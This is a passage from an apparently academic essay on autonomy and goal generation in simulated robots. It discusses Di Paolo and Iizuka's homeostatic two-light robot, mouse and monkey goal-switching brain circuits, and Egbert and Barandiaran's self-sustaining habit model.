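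Di Paolo and Iizuka first rule out two simpler designs. They say an agent is not self-determined if its surroundings alone set its goal. More surprisingly, they say the same of an agent whose goal depends only on what happens inside it, such as one with an internal clock that flips the signal every ten minutes, whatever is falling.

One of Di Paolo and Iizuka's two reasons is that such an agent is blind to its situation and so has "nothing to determine itself against". They think the mathematical sense of autonomy, in which a system of equations is autonomous when nothing outside drives it, is the wrong model for agents. They point out that if blind persistence were the best case of autonomy, we would have to regard mountains as alive, since mountains last much longer than any organism.

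A hunger striker smells the food she refuses and wants it. Her refusal is impressive because the food could have changed her mind, whereas nothing that falls could change the clock's next setting. Her example therefore supports Di Paolo and Iizuka, although it may seem to show that ignoring one's surroundings can be a mark of autonomy.

Their other reason is that a system controlled by one of its own parts is still controlled. The case against the self-instructing agent has to rest on this reason, because the agent isn't blind. Its signal depends jointly on the phase of the oscillator and on what the sensors receive, which is what an intuitive idea of autonomy seems to demand.

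To show that the agent is nevertheless under control, Di Paolo and Iizuka imagine the oscillator in another room, communicating with the rest by radio. The agent would catch and avoid the same objects as before, but we would now say that a device next door was steering it. Only where we draw the agent's boundary has changed. They conclude that this boundary was a matter of convention from the start. The designers could just as well have counted the oscillator as part of the agent's surroundings. In the chemical cycle, by contrast, operational closure determines which reactions belong, regardless of what the chemist thinks.

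In their view, the design only replaces a human controller with a small mechanical one. They expect more sophisticated versions to have the same fault, even where nobody could pick out a separate module. They therefore argue that "autonomy is not a function" but a property of a system's organisation. A designer who starts from goal-setting and looks for a mechanism to produce it risks making autonomy trivial.

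### Brains in other rooms

A functionalist can agree that the oscillator would work just as well next door, because a part's location is irrelevant to its function. Dennett's (1978) well-known story *Where Am I?* illustrates this. He imagines that surgeons remove his brain before a dangerous mission and keep it in a vat in Houston, from which it controls his body by radio. They assure him that the operation is "a mere stretching of the nerves". When his body goes down a tunnel under Tulsa to dismantle a warhead, it seems natural to say that he is doing the job himself, although the brain controlling his body is hundreds of miles away.

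The story shows that a part can steer a body by remote control and still belong to the agent. Di Paolo and Iizuka might reply that Dennett's brain and body are much more closely connected than the oscillator and the agent. In the story, the link carries everything his nerves used to carry, in both directions, and when it stretches beyond a few miles, the radio delay means he can hardly follow a moving object with his eyes. The oscillator receives some input from the sensors and sends back one signal. This difference is real, but it concerns how the parts interact, not how far apart they are. The image of the other room helps us notice how loosely the oscillator is connected to the rest, but it adds little to the argument, because a closely connected part could be in another room too.

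### Circuits that switch an animal's goals

The principle that a controlling part leaves the whole controlled faces a more serious problem, because brains contain circuits that switch goals. Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, found one in the median raphe nucleus, a small region of the mouse brainstem. When they used light to suppress one type of neuron there, mice given twenty new objects stayed with one or a few of them, and when they used it to activate another type, the mice moved quickly from object to object.

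In one of their experiments, thirsty mice did something very close to leaving an assigned task. They had learned to poke their noses into a port and then lick a spout on the opposite wall for water. The box also had ports that had no bearing on the task. When the researchers activated the neurons that promote exploration, the mice left the task and investigated those ports.

Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, report a similar finding in a neighbouring region, the dorsal raphe nucleus. This region showed distinctive activity when monkeys went from the high motivation that accompanied plentiful rewards to the low motivation that scarcity brought on.

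Di Paolo and Iizuka regard living organisms as the clearest examples of autonomous systems, so they can't hold that having a goal-switching circuit rules out autonomy. They need to explain how the mouse's circuit differs from the oscillator. The mouse experiments suggest that one difference is the influence of the animal's own condition on the circuit. Signals from the hypothalamus and the habenula tell the circuit how good or bad things are for the mouse, and can make the mouse persist or give up. When the researchers switched the neurons on with light, they bypassed those signals, so they were arguably controlling the mouse themselves.

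A part and the whole can therefore control each other. Wheeler, who takes a machine's autonomy to be a matter of control over itself, mentions the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins the governor's weights, and as they swing outwards they close the valve that feeds the engine, so each controls the other. Nobody would call a steam engine autonomous for that reason, which means mutual control isn't enough for autonomy. But Di Paolo and Iizuka's principle is plausible only when control runs one way.

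Even the self-instructing agent has a small loop of this kind. Its movements affect how long an object stays in its rays, and so when the oscillator starts to cycle again. But the agent cannot change the rule by which the oscillator sets the signal, because the connections are fixed. However many circles it catches, it becomes no more or less inclined to catch the next one. The oscillator and the evolved network also do not keep each other going. The oscillator would continue to cycle if the network were removed, and the network would still catch whatever the experimenters' signal specified if the oscillator were removed.

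### What gives the signal its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo ask how a controlling part of an agent depends on the rest of it. They criticise the idea of a "value system", a separate component that judges how well an agent is doing and guides its learning or its choice of goals. Merrick (2010), for example, compared several such systems in a Lego robot, where the value system triggers goals and a behavioural system acts on them.

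Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, evolved a simulated two-wheeled robot that drives towards lights. One of its neurons had to estimate how close the robot was to a light, although each of the robot's two light sensors registered only whether a light was in range. The neuron still produced good estimates, using a rule that looks absurd in isolation. Its output was highest when only the left sensor registered the light, middling when both did, and close to zero otherwise. The rule worked because the robot always approached a light from the right and then circled it anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left.

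Next, the researchers kept the estimating neuron unchanged and let the connections between sensors and motors change, keeping the changes that raised its estimate. The robot soon got worse at finding lights, and after fifty rounds of selection it was avoiding them. The changed connections still produced high estimates, but a high estimate no longer meant that the robot was near a light.

One very simple robot can't show that every value system would fail in this way, but it does show that a neuron's activity can match a judgement only because of how the rest of the agent behaves. Similarly, the oscillator's high state amounts to an instruction to catch diamonds only because the evolved network responds to it by catching diamonds; in a different robot, the same signal might turn on a lamp.

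Rohde and Di Paolo accept that animals have brain structures that others call value systems, and that these matter for adaptation. They deny that meaning could be located in such a structure alone. A functionalist can agree, because functionalists usually define a part's role by its relations to other parts and to the surroundings. The experiment counts against locating a function in one component, but it doesn't show that autonomy is something other than a function.

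### Organisation without a special mathematics

The self-instructing agent is a dynamical system, with cycles, phases and stable states. Di Paolo and Iizuka offer as a better model a robot that chooses between two lights, and it runs on the same kind of neurons. The self-instructing agent would have had the same fault if its designers had written it as a few lines of ordinary code, so the dispute is not about whether to describe agents with differential equations or with rules and goals.

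The slogan that autonomy is not a function is also less decisive than it sounds. If a function is a single job, such as producing a goal signal, the oscillator is a good example of a system that does the job without being autonomous. But a functionalist may require more, for instance that the agent's experience shapes how it produces goals and that it can revise them. These requirements also concern organisation, but they don't commit the functionalist to the view that the system must sustain itself under precarious conditions. An agent could meet them without being precarious, and the oscillator example doesn't bear on such an agent, so Di Paolo and Iizuka would need a different argument to show that precariousness is also necessary.

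On Boden's account, the oscillator gets little credit for autonomy, even though the account does not reject functions. Its phase depends slightly on the agent's past, so it gets some credit for indirect response. But its designers built it by hand, and the agent can neither examine nor change it. Boden also notes that people often take unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom, and she suggests that this spontaneity may draw on many constraints from a person's own experience. The oscillator's spontaneity draws on almost no such constraints.

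### Departures that a module causes

If the experimenters want the agent to catch circles, it abandons that task whenever a circle arrives at the wrong phase. Yet the evolved network still follows every signal it receives, as it did when people sent the signals. The agent abandons the task only because something else now sets them.

The cleaning robot at the station could leave its route in the same way if its manufacturer fitted a module that occasionally sent it to the glass doors, depending on the module's own phase and how crowded the hall was. The goal would come from inside the robot, and neither the staff nor the manufacturer could predict when it would go. But leaving the route would be no reason to think the robot more autonomous than before, since it would go just as readily to any other place the module sent it.

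A departure may still be the agent's own even if a module causes it. A mouse that leaves an exhausted food source presumably does so partly because of a circuit in its brainstem. To tell which departures are the agent's own, an observer could give two copies of an agent different histories, then put them in the same situation with their oscillators at the same phase. Two copies of the self-instructing agent would make the same choice, apart from noise, even if one had caught a thousand circles and the other none.

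Some agents that generate goals from built-in motivations would do better on this test. The language-model agent that practises whatever it is improving at would pass, since its choices depend on its earlier successes. One could move its record of progress to another room, but the record would still need constant updates on the agent's attempts. Di Paolo and Iizuka are therefore too quick to say that more sophisticated designs are conceptually no different from the oscillator.

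## A simulated robot whose preference between two lights persists and changes

Di Paolo and Iizuka offer a small wheeled robot as a better model than the self-instructing agent. None of the robot's parts has the job of setting a goal, yet it visits one of two kinds of light many times in a row, ignores the other, and later switches. They built it to find out what a preference could consist of if no single component of an agent contains it.

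### Striving and satisfaction

Iizuka and Di Paolo take their idea of preference partly from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who wrote in 1934 that organisms use only some of the postures and movements available to them, the ones that feel comfortable and correct.

To give a robot something like this, they borrow from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that each thing, as far as it can, "strives to persevere in its being". What it strives for depends on its present condition, so a hungry animal strives for food and a thirsty one for water. The need arises inside the animal, which relieves it by acting on its surroundings.

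The robot's engineering comes from the ultrastable system, an idea of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. An ordinary thermostat has one feedback loop, which turns on the heater when the room gets cold. An ultrastable thermostat would have a second. If the room stayed cold for too long, the device would change its own wiring until it reached a wiring that kept the room warm.

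The robot's wiring is a network of simulated neurons. The robot is in tension when the neurons' activity changes the connections between them, and satisfied when it doesn't. Its striving consists in staying satisfied, or becoming satisfied again, by moving and rewiring itself.

A system that changes only until it can stop changing may seem an odd model for autonomy. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), Stefano Franchi points out that researchers have adopted Ashby's technical results but left his more controversial views about life in the background. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, a commentary on Franchi, agrees that Ashby's machine can be read as exploring the theory that life is heteronomous, or governed from outside, but rejects that theory. Another commentary, *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), replies that we should distinguish the stasis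 of homeostasis from the activity of the organism. That distinction fits the two-light robot, which keeps driving towards lights while its connections are at rest. But it doesn't settle who governs the robot, since the designers decided which activity would leave the connections unchanged.

A simpler design would give the robot two attractors, one for each light. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a system returns to after a small disturbance. The robot would resemble a ball in a tray with two hollows, which stays in one hollow unless a hard knock sends it into the other. Iizuka and Di Paolo deny that a random knock amounts to a change of preference. They want the ball's past positions to deepen and flatten the hollows, so that the robot's past behaviour affects how easily its preference can change.

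### Ten neurons and two regions

The robot has a round body with a motor on each side, two sensors for light A, and two for light B. Of the ten neurons that control it, four receive input from the sensors, two drive the motors, and four are internal. Every neuron connects to every other and follows the same equation as the self-instructing agent's neurons.

In that agent the connections are fixed. In this robot they change according to a second rule. If wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two neurons' firing rates, then

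change in wᵢⱼ per unit of time = ηᵢⱼ zᵢ p(zⱼ)

The learning rate ηᵢⱼ, a number between 0 and 0.9, sets how quickly that connection can change. The term p(zⱼ) depends on how fast the receiving neuron is firing, and for the internal neurons it works as follows:

| Firing rate of the receiving neuron | p | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | Positive | Incoming connections strengthen, and the rate rises |
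| 0.15 to 0.4 | Zero | Connections stay as they are |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Negative | Incoming connections weaken, and the rate falls |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Positive | Incoming connections strengthen, and the rate rises |
| 0.6 to 0.85 | Zero | Connections stay as they are |
| 0.85 to 1 | Negative | Incoming connections weaken, and the rate falls |

Suppose an internal neuron is firing at 0.45, where p is, say, −0.5. A neighbour firing at 0.8 sends it signals through a connection with a learning rate of 0.5. The connection changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.5), or −0.2 per unit of time. The neuron receives less stimulation, and its firing rate falls towards 0.4, where the change stops. If something had pushed the neuron up to 0.55, the rule would have strengthened the connection and driven the firing rate into the higher region. A disturbance that pushes a neuron past 0.5 can therefore leave it settled in a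 different region.

The designers assigned one region of each internal neuron to light A and the other to light B. Light A has the upper region in half of these neurons and the lower region in the other half, so neither light is associated with high activity overall. The sensory and motor neurons have one region each, because two would have biased what the robot sensed and how it moved.

The plasticity rule pushes firing rates back into one region or the other, whatever the robot is doing, and doesn't refer to lights. The method, called homeostatic adaptation, comes from a robot that Di Paolo designed in 2000, which had one region per neuron and one kind of light to approach. When he inverted its visual field, it stopped approaching lights and its firing rates left their regions. Its connections changed until the rates returned, and by then the robot was very likely approaching lights again.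 It could recover from disruptions it had never encountered because evolution had linked its internal stability to good performance. The two-light robot needed two such links, one for each light.

### Training by artificial evolution

Iizuka and Di Paolo produced these ties by selection. They began with a population of 60 simulated robots, which differed in their starting connections, learning rates and other constants. After each round of tests, the best six went into the next generation unchanged. Half of the remaining places went to offspring of two robots and half to mutated copies of a single robot. Robots with higher scores were more likely to contribute.

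Each robot faced four situations:

- a series of eight single lights, all of type A
- a series of eight single lights, all of type B
- eight pairs of lights in which A shone steadily and B flickered
- eight pairs in which B shone steadily and A flickered

In the last two situations the robot earned points by going to the steady light. The flickering light was there so that the robot would learn to reach one light while ignoring another. Each light or pair lasted between 700 and 1,000 time steps, then a new one appeared some distance away. The robot's connections returned to their starting values before every series. Only the last three of the eight trials counted, because the designers didn't want to penalise robots whose connections changed slowly.

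The score for a trial was

(F_D + F_P) × F_H

F_D is the proportion by which the robot reduced its distance from the target, and F_P is the proportion of the trial it spent within 15 units of the target. F_H measures whether the neurons were firing in the right region. At each time step, a neuron contributed 1 if it was in the region assigned to the target light, 0 if it was in the region for the other light, and 0.5 if it was in neither.

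A robot that starts 120 units from light A, finishes 6 units away and spends 40 per cent of the trial close to it would have an F_D of 0.95 and an F_P of 0.4, which add up to 1.35. If its F_H is 0.8, its score is 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08. A second robot that took the same path with an F_H of 0.4 would score 0.54. Evolution was therefore selecting for what happened inside the robot as well as for its behaviour.

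The behaviour was easy to evolve, but robots that also kept their neurons in the appropriate regions were harder to evolve. Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed one successful robot in depth. It could approach more than 100 A lights in succession without losing its internal stability. It was less stable when approaching B lights, because one or two internal neurons sometimes stayed in their A regions.

### A hundred pairs of lights

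The robot then faced 100 pairs of lights that both shone steadily, so nothing indicated which one to visit. It had never met this situation during evolution. On the first pair it wandered off while its connections were still settling, but after that it always went to one light or the other. It visited B until about the 25th pair, then A for about 35 pairs, and it switched four times in all. A robot that chose at random would have switched about 50 times.

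To see whether the changing connections were responsible, the researchers repeated the run and turned off plasticity, once at the 20th pair and once at the 50th. In both cases the robot kept visiting the light it already preferred and didn't switch again in the period tested.

The earlier experiment had frozen the connections only while the robot had a settled preference. Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling*, also froze them during a switch. Their robot had a similar body and the same four training situations, but was controlled by three coupled oscillators. When they froze the connections in the middle of a preference, the robot went to the same light every time. When they froze them during a change from B to A, it went sometimes to one light and sometimes to the other, and over 1,000 trials one choice did not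 help predict the next. With plasticity left on, a choice helped predict others up to about 20 trials away. In this robot, at least, plasticity was needed both for holding a preference that could change and for getting out of indecision.

A functionalist might conclude that plasticity is the robot's goal-changing function, spread across its connections rather than located in a module. Di Paolo and Iizuka can't answer merely that it is spread out, because they say their objection to goal-setting functions applies to distributed ones too. A better answer is that the robot's connections affect which light it visits, and the visit in turn affects whether the connections change.

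Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016), in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, tested how much this two-way influence matters by comparing their three-oscillator robot with a copy that received a recording of the original's sensory input, so the copy's movements didn't affect what it sensed. They then calculated how much information the state of the connections carried about which light the original would reach at the end of the sixth trial. In the original, this information built up steadily over the six trials. In the copy it didn't build up at all, even though the copy's input reflected the original's past choices, which tended to repeat. The result suggests that the robot must act on its surroundings for its connections to store a preference.

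Iizuka and Di Paolo also found that the robot's surroundings help to change its preference. They counted how often the robot switched under three conditions, and counted a preference as lasting only if the robot visited the same light more than three times in a row.

| Condition | Average switches per 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Each new pair appears at a random position | 1.16 |
| Each new pair appears at the same position relative to the robot | 0.25 |
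| The two lights stay where they are for an equivalent time | 0.039 |

The run with four switches was therefore more changeable than usual. When the lights stayed in place, switches were about thirty times rarer but still happened. Where the lights happen to appear clearly contributes to a switch, but doesn't determine it alone, because the same placement can have a large effect at one time and none at another.

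### Commitment and openness

To measure this difference, the researchers saved the complete state of the robot's neurons and body at a chosen moment, which is possible in a simulation but not with an animal. They then restarted the robot many times from that state with the lights at different angles and recorded which light it approached.

The robot was committed to one light in the states from the 20th and 50th pairs. In the state from the 20th pair, it went to B almost wherever the lights were. In some arrangements it turned away from an A light directly in front of it and searched for a B light that its sensors couldn't yet detect. In the state from the 50th pair, it went to A for all but a small range of angles. In the states from the 25th and 95th pairs, it was open to either light, and its choice depended on the arrangement.

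These results show why counting visits would be a poor measure of preference. For some time after the robot changed from B to A, it visited A every time, but in the restarts it went to each light about half the time. An observer who only counted visits would have seen a firm preference for A well before the robot had one. The commitment to A grew later, while the robot kept visiting A lights.

The two-light robot also does well on a test that the self-instructing agent fails. An observer gives copies of an agent different histories and then puts them in the same situation. With the lights arranged the same way, a copy in the robot's state from the 20th pair would usually go to B, and a copy in its state from the 50th pair would usually go to A. The difference comes from what the robot did and encountered between those two pairs.

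Iizuka and Di Paolo identify the autonomy of the robot's behaviour with its movement between committed and open phases, not with how much of that behaviour is caused internally. Even a strongly committed robot steers by what its sensors detect, and an open robot's responses still depend on its internal state.

Di Paolo and Iizuka compare the two phases with ordinary human activity. Somebody reading at a desk ignores the noise outside. When she puts the page down, she is in no hurry to do anything, and a car horn makes her look out of the window. She notices that the garden needs work and goes out to do it. The horn could lead to a new activity only because she had stopped concentrating on her reading.

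The comparison only partly fits the robot. The reader has finished something and has no goal for the moment. The robot never stops pursuing lights, and in its open phase it is undecided only about which of the two to pursue. A ringing telephone could draw the reader into an unplanned conversation, but nothing that happens to the robot could lead it to take up a third activity. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that artificial evolution favours robots that stay by their targets "like moths attracted to a flame", because it selects for reliable performance and against internal instability.

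### Swapped and missing lights

Two further experiments interfered with the robot while it was on its way to a light. Both started from the 50th pair, when the robot preferred A and would normally have reached it in about 750 time steps.

In the first experiment, the two lights swapped places during the robot's approach. When they swapped early, for instance after 150 steps, B was still distant, and the robot kept its preference for A and changed course to follow it. When they swapped after about 350 steps, B appeared so close that the robot went to it and stayed there, despite its earlier preference for A. Swaps at around 340 steps had mixed results.

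The second experiment left the robot with only one light, in three ways:

- **B takes A's place, and A disappears.** If this happened early, the robot did not approach B, even though it had been heading for that very spot. If it happened late, the robot went to B.
- **A takes B's place, and B disappears.** The robot went to A at its new position.
- **A disappears, and B stays where it was.** For most of the times at which the researchers removed A, the robot did not approach B.

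The last two cases are a well-controlled comparison. In both, a single light stands where B originally stood, and the robot's body and neurons are in the same state when the change occurs. The robot finds the light if it is A but usually leaves it alone if it is B. Distance and direction can't explain the difference, because they are identical in both cases. The B sensors evidently work, since the robot had visited B lights for most of the first 25 pairs.

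This is the closest the robot comes to leaving an assigned task. Evolution had rewarded robots for approaching single lights of either type, and Iizuka and Di Paolo say that here "the agent should approach whatever single light is available". They take the robot's refusal as very strong evidence that it was sustaining its preference for A from within.

The refusal is less clearly a departure than this suggests. During evolution, a robot that faced single B lights faced eight in a row, starting with its connections reset. It never had to turn to a lone B after a long spell of visiting A, and no light ever vanished while it was approaching. The first five trials of each series didn't count, so a robot that ignored several B lights before its connections adjusted would have lost no points. In the removal test, the researchers recorded the robot's position after 800 time steps, about the length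 of one training trial.

The two-light robot departs from the task as its designers describe it, but whether it departs from the task it was actually selected for depends on what it would have done over the next few trials. Similarly, if the managers of a railway station train a cleaning robot for a new hall, disregard its first five days of work there, and later move it to another hall, they can't fairly say on the first morning that it has abandoned its job.

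### Preference or failure to adapt

The robot ignored B when B was the only light, but it could still approach A in the same place, and it had preferred B earlier in the same run. So it had not stopped responding properly to lights in general, and it was not permanently insensitive to B. It might still have failed to adjust to a change in some other way.

A subtler objection, which is harder to dismiss, starts from Iizuka and Di Paolo's comparison of the robot's persistence with a well-known mistake that infants make. A baby of seven to twelve months who has found a toy several times in one place will often keep searching there after watching somebody hide it elsewhere. Wood and Di Paolo (2007) reproduced this pattern of errors, and its disappearance with age, using the same mechanism of two homeostatic regions. Most people would say the baby is stuck in a habit of reaching, not that it prefers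 the empty hiding place. If one mechanism produces both kinds of behaviour, its presence in the robot can't show that the robot has a preference rather than a habit.

Their definition doesn't separate the two possibilities either, because a failure to adapt is also a kind of resistance to disturbance. A preference must be able to change, but a habit that gets in the way can change too, as the baby's does.

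Two more measurements would help interpret the removal test. The first is the robot's firing rates, because the published results give only its distance from the remaining light. If the rates stayed in their A regions while the robot passed B by, the plasticity rule had nothing to correct and the robot was, in the model's own terms, satisfied, so it would be wrong to say it was trying to adapt and failing. If the rates had left those regions and the connections were changing, the test ended before the robot finished adjusting. The second is the robot's behavior over ten or twenty trials with lone B lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that goal-directed activity normally ends in success, abandonment or frustration, and that activity which never ends may be compulsive. A robot that searched indefinitely for a light that no longer existed would fit that description.

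Repeating the test when the robot prefers B would also help. The researchers removed lights only when it preferred A, the behaviour this particular robot performed more stably, so its refusal of B might partly reflect that difference in stability. The restarts from the 20th pair make this less likely, since the robot then ignored A just as firmly, but A was never the only light available.

The robot's behaviour meets the published definition of a preference, but it doesn't show a preference in the fuller sense that we apply to people and other animals, and Iizuka and Di Paolo don't claim that it does. They say that a natural preference involves the ability to appreciate the value of a choice, and their model leaves this ability out. A thirsty animal that goes to food instead of water suffers as it gets thirstier. Nothing gets worse for the robot when it ignores light B, except perhaps that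 its connections begin to change.

Even if the refusal is a departure from the task and results from a self-generated preference, it doesn't follow that refusing makes the robot more autonomous. The robot ignores the lone B light because it is committed to A. In an open phase it would presumably have gone to B more readily, and so carried out its task. If autonomy lies in passing between committed and open phases, as the designers believe, the robot is no more autonomous when it refuses than when it complies. A robot that permanently ignored every B light would depart from the task more often, but it would have lost the openness that the designers also require. On their account, the removal test supports at most the weaker reading of the 2007 conjecture, that a departure can be evidence of autonomy.

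### What the designers supplied

Iizuka and Di Paolo's detailed results come from one robot, which they chose because it worked well. They presented it as a demonstration that a preference could arise in this way and left statistical comparison across many evolved robots for later. Aguilera and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that many of their evolved robots behaved similarly, and that the one they studied still formed temporary preferences after they randomly altered its settings.

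The 2007 study also lacks a comparison with controllers that evolved without plasticity. Turning plasticity off in a robot that evolved to rely on it is a different test. Iizuka and Di Paolo predicted that a network with neither plasticity nor homeostatic regions would follow its surroundings and show little persistence, but they found it hard to say what a network with only the regions would do. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an earlier robot, by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, that learned whether a landmark was near its goal even though its connections never changed, so preferences might not need changing connections either.

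A more important limit is how much the designers provided. They chose the two lights, placed the two regions, and rewarded each robot for linking the lights to the regions. The robot's history decides which light it prefers, how firmly and for how long, but it can't come to prefer anything else.

A robot doesn't need a ready-made internal region for each option to have lasting preferences. In the model of Aguilera and colleagues, each oscillator has a single stable zone, a range of timing relative to the others, and nobody assigned a zone to either light. Training rewarded robots for staying in these zones, whichever light they were approaching. The robot still formed preferences for A and for B and moved between them, but it needed designers to make lights matter to it. In their 2016 paper, Aguilera and colleagues say that once their robot "sees" a light it has to reach it, but they credit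 it with "a degree of autonomy" because it can influence which lights it will be sensitive to in future.

Di Paolo and Iizuka ask whether their own robot is an autonomous system and answer, "Not yet." Its body, sensors and connections aren't precarious, so any identity it generated for itself would have to exist in the combined activity of its neurons and movements. Selection also made the robot's needs and behaviour go together, but the link between them is arbitrary. An animal that fails to find food loses the energy it needs to go on looking, whereas light does nothing to keep the robot's neurons running.

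Iizuka and Di Paolo suggest that the next step is to stop fixing the regions in advance and let them form through the robot's own activity, as places where its connections change very little. They expect such a robot would be creating its own goals.

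## A simulated robot whose habits sustain themselves

Seven years later, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) described a robot of roughly this kind in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. In its controller, whatever the robot does leaves a trace that makes it more likely to do the same again, and stable patterns form where the traces build up. Nobody marks out regions beforehand or links them to lights.

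For Egbert and Barandiaran, a habit is a pattern of behaviour that gets stronger with repetition and lasts only because the agent keeps repeating it. They compare it to a trail across a field. People walk where the grass is already thin, which thins it further, and the grass grows back wherever they stop walking.

### How movement leaves a trail

Their simplest robot runs along a straight track and has one motor and one light sensor. At any moment, its motor value and sensor reading give a point on a two-dimensional map whose scales both run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves, the point travels across the map. The controller can change the motor value directly, but the sensor reading changes only when the robot moves toward or away from the light. For a robot with two wheels and two sensors, the map has four dimensions.

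The controller keeps a record of these travels in the form of nodes. Each node is a triple ⟨p, v, w⟩, where p is a point the robot has passed through, v is the direction and speed at which it was moving across the map, and w is a weight that starts at 0. How much a node matters depends first on its closeness to the robot's present point. If r is the distance between the two, then

closeness d = 2 / (1 + e^(1000r²))

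Closeness is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and practically zero at 0.1. It determines whether the node gains or loses weight:

change in w per unit of time = −1 + 10d

Every node therefore fades steadily, and gains weight only while the robot's point is nearby. The weight in turn sets the node's strength:

strength ω = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0025w))

A new node has a strength of 1. Strength approaches 2 as the weight rises and 0 as it falls. Finally, the nodes steer the robot together:

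change in motor values per unit of time = Σ ωd(v + a) / Σ ωd

The sums run over all the nodes, and only the motor parts of v and a count, because the controller can't set its own sensors. The term v makes the robot repeat what it did last time it was in this state. The term a pulls the robot back onto the trail. It is the vector from the present point to the node, minus the part that runs along v. (The formula for a in the original paper contains a misprint, which Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*, put right. The simulations had used the correct version.)

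The controller adds a node whenever Σ ωd at the current point is below 1, meaning the nodes there are sparse or weak. A new node starts to steer the robot only after ten time units, because otherwise the robot would mostly copy what it had just done.

Suppose the robot happens to move back and forth in front of the light, returning to the same states every ten time units. On each lap it spends long enough near a certain node to add 15 to the node's weight, while fading takes away 10. Another node lies on the path the robot first arrived by, and the robot never returns to it.

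| Laps completed | Node on the loop: weight | Strength | Node off the loop: weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.24 | −400 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 400 | 1.46 | −800 | 0.24 |
| 160 | 800 | 1.76 | −1,600 | 0.04 |

At first, the robot has followed the loop only once. After 160 laps, the nodes along it easily outweigh any others within reach, so a small push no longer takes the robot off course. The nodes keep the robot on the loop, and each lap strengthens them again. If each lap had taken twenty time units instead of ten, the first node would have lost 20 for every 15 it gained, and would have faded too. The habit could still continue without that node, because the robot lays new nodes wherever the old ones have become weak enough.

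### Patterns that persisted and patterns that died out

Egbert and Barandiaran first checked that the controller could continue a behaviour after being guided through it. They drove the one-motor robot back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units and then let the nodes take over. The robot continued at about the same distance, amplitude and frequency. When they moved it back to its starting place, it soon returned to the pattern. It couldn't have learned to make wide swings for ten seconds and then narrow ones for ten, because no point on its map marks when to change.

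Next they trained two-wheeled robots for 100 time units, each with one of three simple controllers that drove straight to a light, wiggled towards it, or turned away from it. Every 50 time units they moved the robot to a random place. After training, the robots kept approaching or avoiding the light in the way they had been trained, for longer than the nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement.

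The third experiment involved no training. The researchers scattered 5,000 nodes along 100 random walks through the map and released the robot from random positions for 100 time units at a time. They sorted its later movements by eye into five repeating patterns, one of which was a loop around the light shaped like a rounded square. All five kept this robot fairly close to the light. Robots with other random nodes formed habits that kept them away from the light, or a mix of both kinds.

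Other patterns brought about their own end. One robot turned in tight loops, each slightly nearer the light than the last, until its sensor readings reached a part of the map where different nodes began to control its movement.

The trained robots give better evidence than untrained ones that repetition sustains a habit. An unvisited node loses only about an eighth of its strength in 100 time units, so a single untrained run can show a robot falling into a pattern but not much about what sustains it.

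*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) tests this more strictly with a later version of the model, in which a node stops steering altogether when its weight falls to zero and a robot in an unfamiliar state moves at random. Ten robots had sensors for light, and ten had sensors that responded to how fast the robot was approaching a source of sound. Some robots quickly settled into one pattern and kept it for the whole run, while others formed several. One light-sensing robot acquired a habit at about 250 time units, dropped it, and took it up again at about 1,250. Those few repetitions kept the nodes alive until near the end of the run. The investigators picked this robot for detailed study because it had varied habits and returned to old ones, so it doesn't show how common such returns are.

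The designers of these robots don't choose the habits, but they do affect which ones can form. In a further 50 runs with each kind of sensor, robots with the same kind of sensor used their motors more similarly than robots with different kinds. Zarco and Egbert (2019), in *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, similarly found that the type of random movement a robot starts with influences the habits it forms.

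### A behaviour with its own survival conditions

Di Paolo and Iizuka left open whether a pattern of behaviour could sustain itself precariously without a self-built body. The habit model is a good candidate. The robot's wheels and sensors are durable, but its habit is precarious because the behaviour depends on nodes that fade when the behaviour stops.

This is only partly true in the 2014 version. Its steering formula divides by the total strength of the nodes, so a badly faded node still directs the robot if no stronger one is nearby. A neglected habit can no longer compete with other habits, but a robot that wandered back into a part of the map with no stronger nodes might well resume it. The 2022 version removes this exception by switching faded nodes off.

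The robot's habits count as self-sustaining because they renew themselves as they fade. The designers did write the fading in, as a −1 in the weight rule that they could delete, but anyone who simulates a living cell also has to write in how fast its chemicals break down.

A habit like this has a standard of success that no designer chose. To survive, it has to lead the robot back to the states in which the habit began, before its nodes fade. The square circuit does this, but the drifting loop doesn't. *Using enactive robotics* identifies a habit's norms with these conditions for survival, and distinguishes having a problem from solving one. A bacterium that swims towards food has a problem as well as solving it, because it will die without food. A self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to a restaurant solves the passenger's problem, not one of its own.

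It is harder to say whether the norm that a habit should survive belongs to the robot or only to the habit. If all the robot's habits died out, it would have lost nothing it needs, since it would still have its body and controller, and in the 2022 version it would move at random until it formed new habits. The norm belongs to the robot only if the robot, as an agent, consists of its habits. The 2022 study takes this view when it describes a robot's collection of habits as "a form of sensorimotor self".

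### Whether a new habit brings autonomy or rigidity

Suppose the manufacturer of the station cleaning robot gives it this controller and drives it round its route until the route becomes a habit. Then builders close platform two for several months. The robot can no longer finish its round, the nodes for the route fade, and it starts repeating a circuit between the glass doors and the newspaper stand. When the platform reopens, the robot keeps repeating the new circuit.

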